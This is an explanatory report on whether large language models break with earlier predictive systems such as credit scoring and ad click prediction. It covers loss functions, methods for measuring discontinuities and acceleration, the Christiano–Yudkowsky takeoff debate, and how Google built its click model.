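# Whether large language models mark a discontinuity from earlier predictive systems

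## What predictive systems do, and what the question asks

A predictive system is software in live use that estimates the probability of an outcome from past data, so that a person or another program can use the estimate. The outcome may be a loan default, a click on an advertisement or the next word of a sentence. Lenders have run such systems since the mid-twentieth century, and web companies later built search, advertising and recommendation on them. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, estimate the probability of the next piece of text, so they are predictive systems too.

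Researchers disagree about whether LLMs continue this history or break with it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) places them in a line with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and describes them as statistical models that estimate the probability of long sequences of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, calls the arrival of prompting, where a user types a request and the model continues the text, "a revolution". These descriptions are compatible, and part of the dispute comes from using the word "discontinuity" for several different claims.

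### The prediction loop

Credit scoring shows the steps. A lender collects records of past accounts, each with the facts known when the borrower applied and whether the borrower later repaid. Most loans are repaid, so the hard part is finding enough defaults. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) gives a traditional rule of thumb of at least 1,500. The lender then fits a model, using a statistical procedure to weight each characteristic of the borrower by how well it helps separate bad loans from good ones. For a new applicant, the model turns the same characteristics into a score, which the lender uses to grant or refuse the loan or to set the interest rate. When the borrower repays or defaults, the lender adds that outcome to the records for the next model.

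An organization using a predictive system collects past outcomes, fits a model to them, makes predictions, acts on them, records what happens, and repeats the process. Most of the expense comes at the start. Scoring a few million applicants costs a lender little more than scoring a few hundred. The Federal Reserve Board thinks that without this kind of scoring, lenders probably could not have made small loans to very large numbers of people at the rates they offered in 2007.

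Even a good prediction doesn't determine which action to take. Suppose a lender earns $1 on every loan repaid and loses $10 on every default. It breaks even at a default probability of 1 in 11, about 9%, so it should turn away an applicant with a 10% chance of default, even though that applicant will very probably repay. This is why the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that accuracy is seldom the right measure once predictions are used to make decisions.

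A better predictor can make the whole system worse. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) considers a change to the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine Bing that would probably have made its click estimates more accurate. The change would also have lowered the estimates for some ads in the second position on the page and moved them to the sidebar, where they attract less attention. The likely net result was fewer clicks and less revenue. This conclusion rests on logged data, not a live trial, and the paper notes that hidden factors could reverse it. Still, it is a reason to measure improvements in prediction separately from improvements in what a system achieves.

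A predictive system's actions affect which outcomes can be recorded, and therefore the data for later models. A lender can record repayment only for applicants it accepted, and a search engine can record clicks only on ads it showed. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) gives the example of a search engine that scores results for "newsiness", using a model fitted to data in which newsy results attract many clicks. If the engine features a high-scoring result, the prominence itself brings clicks, which raise the newsiness score and lead the engine to feature the result even more.

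### From credit scores to chatbots

Credit scoring emerged in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers used it, and mortgage lenders followed in the 1990s. In 2012 Bottou and colleagues listed search engines, ad placement and recommendation as web-scale applications that ran on learned models. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) reports that Google's click model made many billions of predictions a day. OpenAI released GPT-3, the first system that counts as an LLM in this report, in 2020, and ChatGPT in November 2022.

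Language models have a separate, older history. Around 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter to measure how much information English carries. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM built models that predicted words for speech recognition between 1975 and 1985 and, according to Jurafsky and Martin, invented the term "language model". "Earlier predictive systems" can therefore mean systems like credit scores and click models, which did different work from an LLM, or older language models, which did the same work less well. An LLM might look like a clean break from the first group and like the next step after the second.

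### What a click model and a language model share

A click model estimates the probability that a user will click on an ad if it appears. A language model estimates the probability of every token that could come next in a given text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are single tokens, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein.

Both models compute their estimates from numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the estimates fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Meta trained its LLM Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. But parameter counts in the billions are not unique to language models, because Google's click model already had billions in 2013.

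Both kinds of model are trained using log loss, which measures how wrong a predicted probability was. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose a click model gives an ad a 0.02 probability of being clicked. If the user does not click, the model gave 0.98 to what happened, so the loss is -ln(0.98), about 0.02. If the user clicks, the loss is -ln(0.02), about 3.91. Similarly, if a language model gives a probability of 0.25 to the word that comes next, the loss is -ln(0.25), about 1.39. The loss is zero when the model gives the actual outcome a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

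For clicks, the loss on a single showing of an ad is

-y ln(p) - (1 - y) ln(1 - p)

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A language model extends this from two possible outcomes to a whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, treat each word as a class, so that predicting the next word becomes a matter of classifying the text so far.

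Log loss suits both jobs because, over many cases, predicting the true probability gives the lowest average loss. If 2% of showings end in a click, a model that predicts 0.02 every time has an average loss of about 0.098. Overestimating the probability at 0.10 raises the average loss to 0.149, and underestimating it at 0.001 raises the loss to 0.139.

The two losses in the worked example are not comparable, so log loss cannot be used to locate a discontinuity between click models and LLMs. At a click rate of 50%, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.69, seven times the figure for a 2% rate, which is why McMahan and colleagues compare models only on exactly the same data. A loss of 1.39 on a next word is a good result, because a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

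The adjustment also works in a similar way. After each example, training shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. In Google's click model, the size of the shift depends on the prediction minus the outcome, which was 0.02 after the non-click above and would have been 0.98 in the opposite direction after a click. Google's model had a single layer of parameters, while an LLM has many, and training passes the correction back through all of them.

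*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) connects this loss to the length of a coded message. With logarithms to base 2, a token with probability 0.25 takes exactly 2 bits, so a model that predicts text well could also be used to store it in less space. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of LLM training, still minimises the same loss, according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026).

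Language models closely resemble click models in pretraining, but later stages of training make a finished chatbot less similar. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, still uses log loss, on examples of requests and good responses. Preference alignment then trains the model towards responses that people (or another model) chose over others, and a further stage rewards it for reaching correct answers to problems in mathematics or logic.

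### One number, or a text

The visible difference is in the output. A click model produces one number per ad, and that number is used for one decision. Roughly speaking, a search auction system multiplies the number by the advertiser's bid and ranks the ads by the result.

A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program can pick a token at random in proportion to those probabilities. Given the phrase "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin's example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the program picks "all", it adds the word to the phrase and runs the model again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 times 0.77, or about 0.34. Repeating the step produces a sentence, then a page. Developers usually adjust the probabilities before each pick with a setting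 called temperature. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which makes the output nearly predictable.

Sampling turns a predictor into something that answers questions. Web text contains many lists of questions with their answers, so after "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a well-trained model gives a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin". A language model can also do the kind of job earlier predictive systems did. To classify a film review, a program can compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word and ignore all other words. A click model cannot answer questions, because sampling from it yields only a simulated click or non-click.

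However, this way of generating text is older than credit scoring. Shannon suggested sampling from a language model in 1948. If something changed with LLMs, it was the quality of the text or the uses people found for it.

Language models also differ from earlier predictive systems in their feedback loops. A lender must wait to see whether borrowers default, whereas ordinary text already contains the outcome to be predicted, which is the next word. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) says that a model feedback loop exists only where the new training data depend on earlier decisions. By that criterion, pretraining on text that people wrote before the model existed does not create a feedback loop. One starts to form when developers train on ratings of a model's answers, or on web pages that models helped to write.

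### Three claims under one word

A discontinuity can be a jump, a change of pace, or a difference in kind. Suppose a translation program's error rate has fallen by one percentage point a year for a decade. If it falls by five points one year and then goes back to falling by one, that is a jump, equal to five years of progress at the earlier rate. If it instead falls by two points a year from some date on, that is a change of pace. If the error rate carries on as before, but people discover that the program can also draft contracts, that is a difference in kind, meaning a change in what a system can be used for that no earlier scale measured. Any of the three can occur without the others, and each needs its own test.

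Each can also concern capability, meaning what a system can do, or adoption, meaning the decisions of people and firms to use it, so there are six questions in all. Diffusion is the spread through a whole society that results from those decisions. Capability and adoption don't always rise together. Credit scoring worked well enough for some retailers in the late 1950s, yet it took about two decades to reach most of the largest lenders. A method could also improve at a steady rate for years and then spread all at once because somebody made it free and easy to use.

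| Claim | Asked of capability | Asked of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | Did one model land years ahead of the earlier trend? | Did use leap far beyond the earlier trend in a single step? |
| Change of pace | Have systems improved faster ever since? | Has use grown faster ever since? |
| Difference in kind | Can the systems do work that no earlier scale measured? | Do people use them in roles that earlier predictors never had? |

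The textbook's "revolution" can be read mainly as a claim about a change in kind. Jurafsky and Martin mean that researchers, who used to label data and train a separate classifier for each task, can now type the task in instead. The case for continuity is more mixed. Farrell and colleagues deny that LLMs are intelligent agents, but they call them a new kind of cultural and social technology and say that the comparison with print and markets suggests a greater potential impact. Someone can therefore think that LLMs are statistical models of text, much like Jelinek's, and still expect them to change a society as deeply as printing did.

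## How to tell a discontinuity from a trend

Technologies often look abrupt to people who did not follow them before they became famous. To call an advance a discontinuity, an analyst needs a record of earlier progress and a rule for how far beyond that record the advance must go. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, worked out such a rule between 2015 and 2019 while searching the history of technology for sudden advances.

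### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. A researcher picks a metric, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and collects its values over time. For each new data point, the researcher estimates how fast the metric had been improving until then, usually treating the earlier trend as a straight line or as exponential growth. The next step is to work out how many years the old rate would have needed to produce the same gain, and to subtract the years that actually passed. For a straight-line trend:

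discontinuity in years = (new value - last value) / previous yearly rate - years elapsed

Suppose a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and its last value, five years ago, was 600 units. A new invention reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the researcher instead assumes exponential growth of a third of a percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at 600, the discontinuity is about 81 years.

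The subtraction excludes progress that only catches up with the earlier trend. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress comes at once, the formula gives zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It adds the label "robust" when a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. This label is meant to exclude cases where the earlier data were so sparse or noisy that a surprising point was always likely.

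Another rule covers trends that speed up permanently. After one surprising point, AI Impacts still expects the old rate. After two in a row, it accepts that a faster period has begun and measures the third point against the new rate. In the example, suppose the metric rises from 800 to 1,000 over the next five years, and then to 1,200 over the five after that. By the time it reaches 1,200, the expected rate is 40 units a year, so the last gain does not count as a discontinuity.

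AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applies the method to 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress. The researchers traced 88 such discontinuities to 63 events, but judged only 20 of the 88 robust. Ten events produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century in at least one metric. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, at about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

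To find these trends, AI Impacts asked the public for examples of abrupt progress, offered a bounty for them, and searched for images of abrupt graphs. It says that its sample is probably heavily skewed towards large discontinuities, and that the results give only a loose upper bound on how common they are in similar trends. Even in this sample, an average of 1.4% of new data points in a trend were robust jumps of a century or more, so a jump of that size for LLMs would be rare.

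Two of the trends concern AI, and neither contained a discontinuity of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate in a yearly image-recognition contest, which a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet's absence from the list may seem surprising, because its win is often treated as the start of the current AI boom.

But the ten-year threshold is hard for AI to meet. If the old rate in the example had been 20 units a year, the same leap from 600 to 800 would have been worth only five years. A metric that doubles every year would have to rise about a thousandfold at once to land ten years ahead. The image contest also had only two years of earlier results, which is a weak basis for projecting the next decade. An advance can therefore startle people in the field without counting as a ten-year discontinuity.

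The method also needs at least two earlier data points. If researchers invent a test because a new system can suddenly do something, there are no earlier results to compare with, and the formula cannot be applied. The method can therefore miss a difference in kind.

### Testing for a change of pace

Progress can speed up greatly without a jump. AI Impacts found that the yearly improvement in land speed records rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, starting just after the first jet-propelled vehicle. Yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records. Similarly, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press, and this change may matter more than any single data point.

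The simplest way to test for a change of pace is to fit one straight line to the data, then fit two lines that meet at a date called the breakpoint. If the two lines fit much better, the slope probably changed. An analyst who already has a date in mind, such as the release of GPT-3, can test that date alone. Often nobody knows the breakpoint in advance, so a program tries many dates and keeps the one that fits best.

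Searching many dates for a break makes the evidence for one look stronger than it is. If a series has a steady trend with some random noise, an analyst who tests one date at the usual 5% level will find a false break one time in 20. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false break would be 1 - 0.95^20, or about 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. An analyst who reports only the most convincing date, with its ordinary 5% test, ignores this higher error rate. A fairer check is to simulate many steady series with the same amount of noise, run the same search on each, and see how often chance alone produces a break as convincing as the one in the actual data.

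One method in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) searches the data for a breakpoint, the date when the slope of a trend changes. It chooses between one line and two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with every extra number a curve needs. With 20 data points, a break that adds two numbers (its date and the new slope) has to cut the total squared error by about 26% to get the better score. This penalty gives some protection against false breaks, but it counts the date like any other number, even though searching many dates gives the curve more opportunities to fit noise.

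A better safeguard is to judge curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them. Epoch AI compares eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. It fits each curve to the earliest models only, using at least four or five data points, and uses it to predict the scores of later models. It then adds one more model to the fitting data and repeats. It selects the curve with the smallest typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI chose that horizon in advance, which removes one opportunity to pick a favorable result.

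This comparison still involves choices that could affect the result. Companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also ran the comparison on daily values interpolated between record-setting models. It dropped individual data points to see whether a different curve would then predict best, a check it describes as approximate rather than a formal test. On three of its four metrics, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the test is stronger evidence of a speed-up than of any particular growth rate.

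Unlike lines that meet at a breakpoint, separate lines allow a jump and a change of slope together. But someone has to sort the models into groups, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean, because developers changed several things within the same few months. Testing the lines on unseen scores does not fully remove the advantage they get from groups chosen in hindsight.

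Epoch AI looks for acceleration in data from 2023 onward, so it compares LLMs with other LLMs. Testing whether LLMs broke with earlier systems in the same way would need a metric that goes back before 2020.

### How the choice of metric changes the answer

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is a standard example of a revolutionary machine. AI Impacts lists eight metrics that a new gin might affect, including cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning, injuries to workers and the number of gins in use. It estimates that Whitney's gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds ginned per person per day, but tentatively doubts that there was a large discontinuity in cost relative to the value of the cotton.

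The differences can be much greater than that. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. But AI Impacts found no discontinuity in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015 when it measured progress by the amount of information a system could carry multiplied by the distance. Nuclear weapons were 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar.

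Some kinds of metric seem to jump more often than others. AI Impacts separated features, meaning desirable characteristics such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to a technology's purpose. Product features accounted for 73 of the 88 discontinuities, in 16 trends, while measures of product performance accounted for two, in six trends. These groups are small and hand-picked, but the lesson applies to language models. A model's parameter count is a feature, like a ship's tonnage, and a sudden increase in it may be a poor guide to how well the model translates a letter.

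Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity also depends on the assumed shape of the trend, so an analyst who is free to choose the curve after seeing the data can make many jumps disappear. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities of more than ten years if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth. The same change of curve reduces the lead of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, from about 400 years ahead of the trend to 11 or 13.

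Adding two quantities together can also make steady growth look sudden. In a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post about AI and economic growth, a reader imagines an economy in which AI can fully replace human workers and its output triples every year. Suppose human output stays fixed at 1:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
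| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

AI output grows at a constant rate throughout. Someone who tracked only the whole economy would accurately report almost no change for two years and explosive growth by the fifth.

### Smooth progress and sudden usefulness

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the dangers of advanced AI, argued about this in September 2021, after GPT-3 and before ChatGPT. Their subject was "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from limited influence to transforming the world. In a 2018 essay, Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The economy in the table narrowly fails this test, because its total output grows by a factor of 1.98 in the four years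 before it starts to double annually.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript in which Yudkowsky responds to the essay and the two then debate it. Christiano argues that developers try to make AI useful, and that useful systems earn money. If a system could transform the economy, a somewhat worse one would have been worth a great deal six months earlier, and somebody would have built it. He therefore expects AI to become more useful gradually, passing through the range of human ability in most fields instead of leaping over it.

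Yudkowsky agrees that every invention has forerunners, but he rejects the inference that almost the same technology produces a good part of the same effect. He says that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled 10% as many transactions a year earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but those prototypes didn't fly 80% slower.

His clearest example is a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. After 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons shrinks to about 0.00005 of its starting size if the factor is 0.999, but grows to about 22,000 times that size if the factor is 1.001. An engineer who raises the factor slowly and evenly will therefore see a steady rise in the factor but a violent change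 in the number of neutrons.

Predictive systems can have more ordinary thresholds. Suppose a translator needs ten minutes to translate a page from scratch, or one minute to correct each error in a machine's draft. If the machine starts at 14 errors a page and makes one fewer each year, it saves her no time for the first four years. After five years it saves her a minute a page, so she has a reason to use it, even though it improved no more that year than in any other. Across a whole profession the change would be less abrupt, because slower translators would switch earlier and faster ones later. Adoption looks most sudden when many people have roughly the same threshold.

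Christiano can accept that thresholds exist, but he argues that when many well-funded teams work on the same problem, they have already made the easy improvements, so it's hard for any of them to leap ahead. He thinks a jump is more likely in a neglected area. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Progress in computer Go had depended on individual programmers until a large laboratory took an interest. He puts the resulting jump at a few years. Six days later, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating it.

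Yudkowsky answers that major inventions often come from the edge of a busy field. Total spending on vehicles was large when the Wright brothers flew, but little of it went to aircraft like theirs. His disagreement with Christiano depends on where important advances happen and whether someone is already selling slightly worse versions of them. For LLMs, unlike for a future takeoff, this is a historical question. Christiano's picture fits better if companies were already running weaker language models in popular products before 2020, while Yudkowsky's fits better if the key step came from a line of work that most companies ignored.

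Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether progress in AI as a whole can be measured. Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls, how the quality of results changes when resources stay fixed, or, for Go, how players' ratings rise with time or research spending. Yudkowsky thought the fall in computation would be interesting to measure but was not convinced that it was related to anything important.

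Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to the question about LLMs when Christiano asked about graphs of a model's loss against its size. Yudkowsky asked whether such graphs jump when researchers introduce the transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs. Christiano thought not, although he had only one good graph in mind. He thought transformers helped significantly on existing tasks, but not hugely compared with making models bigger. Yudkowsky replied that a dangerous technology might start with no great jump on existing tasks, then spread to tasks that few people were working on and improve much faster there. He had earlier remarked that many abilities seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

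This exchange gives a good reason to look beyond the average score. But an impression that the newer model can suddenly do many new things is weak evidence by itself, since people notice successes and may not have tried the same tasks on the earlier model. A proper comparison would give both models the same tasks, including some chosen without regard to how well the newer model does them.

### Measures that span click models and LLMs

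Log loss cannot put click models and LLMs on a common scale, and neither can benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. A click model can't answer mathematics questions, for example. A researcher could use an LLM to estimate the chance of a click, but that would compare the two only on click prediction.

Parameter counts are available for both click models and LLMs, but comparing them is misleading. A typical click model has separate parameters for a vast number of possible features, such as a particular search word or advertiser, and uses only the few that apply to each prediction. Many LLMs use nearly all their parameters on every token, so they can do far more computation per prediction than a click model with the same number of parameters.

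Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, accounts for this difference. A common rule of thumb for an LLM that uses all its parameters is six operations per parameter per token. By this rule, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train its 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. An engineer could, in principle, also calculate the training compute of a click model, a chess program or a translation system.

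The best-known long series on training compute comes from the researchers behind Epoch AI. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, found that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. It also identified a group of much larger models that began to appear in late 2015. A 2024 update by Epoch AI found that training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every five or six months. On this measure, the pace changed around 2010, with the rise of deep learning, rather than with the appearance of GPT-3 in 2020.

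That result counts against the idea that LLMs began a new era in computing inputs. The inputs for language models may still have grown unusually fast compared with the wider field, and the choice of 2010 as a dividing line deserves the same caution as any other breakpoint. The series also covers commercial advertising and recommendation models poorly, because companies seldom publish what they spend on training them. A model that predicts clicks and learns continuously from new traffic may not have a single training run to count.

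Compute measures what developers put into a system. Christiano suggested revenue as one option for measuring output, but a search company's advertising revenue depends on its audience and market position as well as its click model. Yudkowsky also pointed out that competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value of what it provides.

Two rougher measures cover both kinds of system. One is breadth, the number of different tasks that a single trained model can perform. The count depends on how finely one divides the tasks, since translation could be one task or a hundred language pairs. A sensible unit is a job for which developers previously trained a separate system. By that standard, an ad model that predicts clicks in 50 countries does one job, while a model that translates, summarises and classifies reviews does three.

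The other is speed of adoption, the time from a system's release until a stated share of its potential users rely on it. Comparisons need to account for who decides to adopt the system. When a search company installs a new click model, millions of people encounter its predictions the same day without choosing to. A chatbot gains users as individuals decide to use it, so the two user counts are not directly comparable.

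### Five criteria for the cases

No single measure settles all three claims about LLMs. The following questions apply to any of the systems, from click models to agents:

1. Did a result land at least ten years ahead of a trend that people were already measuring, with two or more earlier data points? Where the record is short or the field moves quickly, a smaller lead is still some evidence of a jump, provided that the earlier trend was clear.
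2. Did progress stay faster afterwards? The faster rate should appear in data that nobody used to choose the breakpoint, and preferably on more than one metric.
3. How many jobs can one trained model do that previously needed separately trained systems? A sharp rise is evidence of a difference in kind, even if scores on the old jobs improve at their usual rate.
4. How long did the system take to reach a stated share of its potential users, and did those users choose it themselves or did a company choose for them?
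5. How much did computation, data and research spending rise over the same period? If ten times the spending bought a gain that the earlier trend would have predicted for that price, the change was in the budget and not in what the method could do.

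## Predicting clicks on advertisements

Click prediction became valuable when search engines began charging advertisers for clicks instead of showings. From 1994, web ads mostly sold for a flat fee per thousand showings. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) traces the change to 1997, when a company later called Overture let advertisers bid for keywords and pay only when someone clicked. Overture put the highest bid at the top of the page. Google opened a pay-per-click auction in February 2002 and ranked ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score, which at first was the ad's estimated click-through rate (CTR). In 2005, auctions of this type brought in over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion in revenue.

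### Why the lower bid can win

Under pay-per-click, a search engine earns nothing from showing an ad unless the user clicks on it. Suppose advertiser A bids $2.00 for an ad with a click-through rate of 1%, and advertiser B bids $0.80 for an ad with a click-through rate of 3%. A's ad earns an average of 2.0 cents per showing and B's earns 2.4 cents, so B should get the better position even though it bids less than half as much.

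B doesn't pay its full bid. Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, gives the rule that the major search engines used, under which an advertiser pays the lowest price that keeps its position:

price per click = next ad's bid × next ad's predicted CTR / winner's predicted CTR

B therefore pays 2.0 cents divided by 0.03, or about 67 cents a click, and the search engine earns 2.0 cents a showing on average. If it had ranked the ads by bid alone and charged the next-highest bid, A would have won and paid 80 cents a click, or 0.8 cents a showing on average. With these bids, using the CTR brings in two and a half times the revenue and three times the clicks. Yahoo still ranked ads by bid alone in June 2006. The real difference was probably smaller, since advertisers adjust their bids to the rules.

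The formula also rewards advertisers for writing ads that people want to click. Google (2008) told advertisers that an ad with twice the quality of a competitor's costs roughly half as much per click.

### What a wrong estimate costs

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual click rates, so that about 3% of the showings it scores at 3% end in a click. The auction needs calibrated predictions because it uses them to set prices as well as to order the ads. The table shows what happens to A and B when the predictions are wrong but the true CTRs remain 1% and 3%.

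| Predicted CTR for A | Predicted CTR for B | Winner | Price per click | Average revenue per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | B | $0.67 | 2.0 cents |
| 1% | 4% | B | $0.50 | 1.5 cents |
| 1.5% | 3% | A | $1.60 | 1.6 cents |
| 1.5% | 4.5% | B | $0.67 | 2.0 cents |

In the second row, the ads are in the right order, but the search engine loses a quarter of its revenue because it charges B too little. The loss would be $5 million over a billion such showings. In the third row, the wrong ad wins, revenue falls by a fifth, and users click a third as often.

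The last row overestimates both CTRs by half, and the errors cancel. But search engines also have to decide whether an ad is worth showing at all. Bing showed only ads whose bid times predicted CTR exceeded a threshold (Ling, Deng and colleagues, 2017, *Model Ensemble for Click Prediction in Bing Search Ads*). If every estimate is too high, ads that shouldn't be shown will pass the threshold.

### Google's model in 2013

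McMahan and colleagues describe a model that used features of the search and the ad, such as the words in each and the country. The data were sparse, meaning that typically only a few hundred of the model's billions of features applied to any one showing of an ad.

Google used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. To make a prediction, the program adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the total, s, into a probability:

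p = 1 / (1 + e^(-s))

A total of -4.6 gives a probability of about 1%. If the ad also has a feature with a weight of 1.1, the total rises to -3.5 and the probability to about 3%.

The program trained the model continuously on a stream of new ad showings, using each one once, first to test the model and then to adjust it. Because the model made each prediction before training on the outcome, Google could measure accuracy on all its data without setting any aside.

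#### Keeping most weights at zero

Most features are nearly useless for predicting clicks. In some of Google's models, half of the distinct features occurred only once in billions of training examples. Google copied the finished models to many data centres, where each non-zero weight took up memory, so it wanted a training method that would leave most weights at exactly zero.

Ordinary gradient descent, which shifts a weight slightly after each example, does this badly. Engineers can add a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, but the small steps almost never land on zero itself. Google's solution was an algorithm called FTRL-Proximal (the letters stand for "Follow The Regularized Leader"). For each feature it stores a running total, z, of the corrections that the examples call for, and it calculates the weight from this total:

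- w = 0 if z lies between -λ and λ
- w = -η(z - λ) if z is above λ
- w = -η(z + λ) if z is below -λ

Here λ is a threshold that the engineers choose and η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments. While the weight is zero, z is simply the sum of prediction minus outcome over the examples that contain the feature. (Once the weight leaves zero, the algorithm also adjusts z for the weight's current value.)

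Suppose λ is 1, η is 0.1, and the model predicts a 2% chance of a click each time. A showing with a rare feature ends in a click, which adds 0.02 - 1 = -0.98 to z. This is within the threshold, so the weight stays at zero. If a second showing with the feature also ends in a click, z reaches -1.96 and the weight becomes 0.096. At this threshold, a feature that occurs only once always keeps a weight of zero, because one example cannot move z by as much as 1.

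With a threshold of zero, FTRL-Proximal produces the same weights as ordinary gradient descent, so its advantage is a smaller model rather than better predictions. Google compared FTRL-Proximal with a simple rule that ignores a feature until it has occurred a set number of times. When the engineers tuned the rule to match FTRL-Proximal's accuracy, the resulting model had more than three times as many non-zero weights.

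#### A separate learning rate for each feature

The paper's largest gain in accuracy came from changing the learning rate. In slides for a talk on the work, McMahan and colleagues imagine one model that trains on a million English searches in the United States and 100 Icelandic searches in Iceland. A good learning rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of examples, which is 0.001 for the American searches and 0.1 for the Icelandic ones. If the model used the low rate for both, the Icelandic weights would hardly move from their starting values, while the high rate would make the American weights swing back and forth with each new click.

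Google instead gave each feature its own learning rate, which falls as more examples of that feature appear. It measured the result with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen click higher than a randomly chosen non-click. One minus AUC is the share of these pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Separate rates reduced that share by 11.2% compared with the best single rate. McMahan and colleagues considered a 1% reduction large for Google's ads.

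#### Correcting the probabilities

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would not reflect the error in the second row of the auction table. Google therefore added a calibration step after the model. If ads with a predicted CTR of 4% get clicks on only 3% of showings, the step lowers those predictions to 3%. It can stretch or compress the scale but cannot reverse the order of two predictions.

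Google also had to keep its methods for reducing its training data from distorting the probabilities. Because clicks are rare, it trained on every search that led to an ad click and only a fraction of the rest. Suppose 1,000 searches with one ad each produce 20 clicks, and Google keeps a tenth of the 980 searches without a click. The click-through rate in the remaining data would be 20 in 118, or 17%. Counting each kept non-click ten times restores the true rate of 2%.

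McMahan and colleagues say that without strong assumptions, no calibration method has a theoretical guarantee in a live system, because of the feedback loop between the system's predictions and the clicks it records.

### From linear models to neural networks

Logistic regression adds up a separate weight for each feature. It can learn one weight for the word "car" in a search and another for "vehicle" in an ad, but to use the combination it needs a separate feature for the pair, which engineers have to create. It also can't learn a weight for a pair that does not appear in its training data.

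One remedy is to let decision trees find useful combinations of features. A decision tree sorts showings of ads with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user has clicked on similar ads before and then whether the ad is new. Facebook used many such trees to convert the original features into new ones, which a logistic regression then used to predict clicks. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that the two methods together did over 3% better than either alone, on a service with more than 750 million daily users. The choice of features mattered most, especially features that recorded the history of the user or the ad. Fresher data and better learning rates and sampling added only a little.

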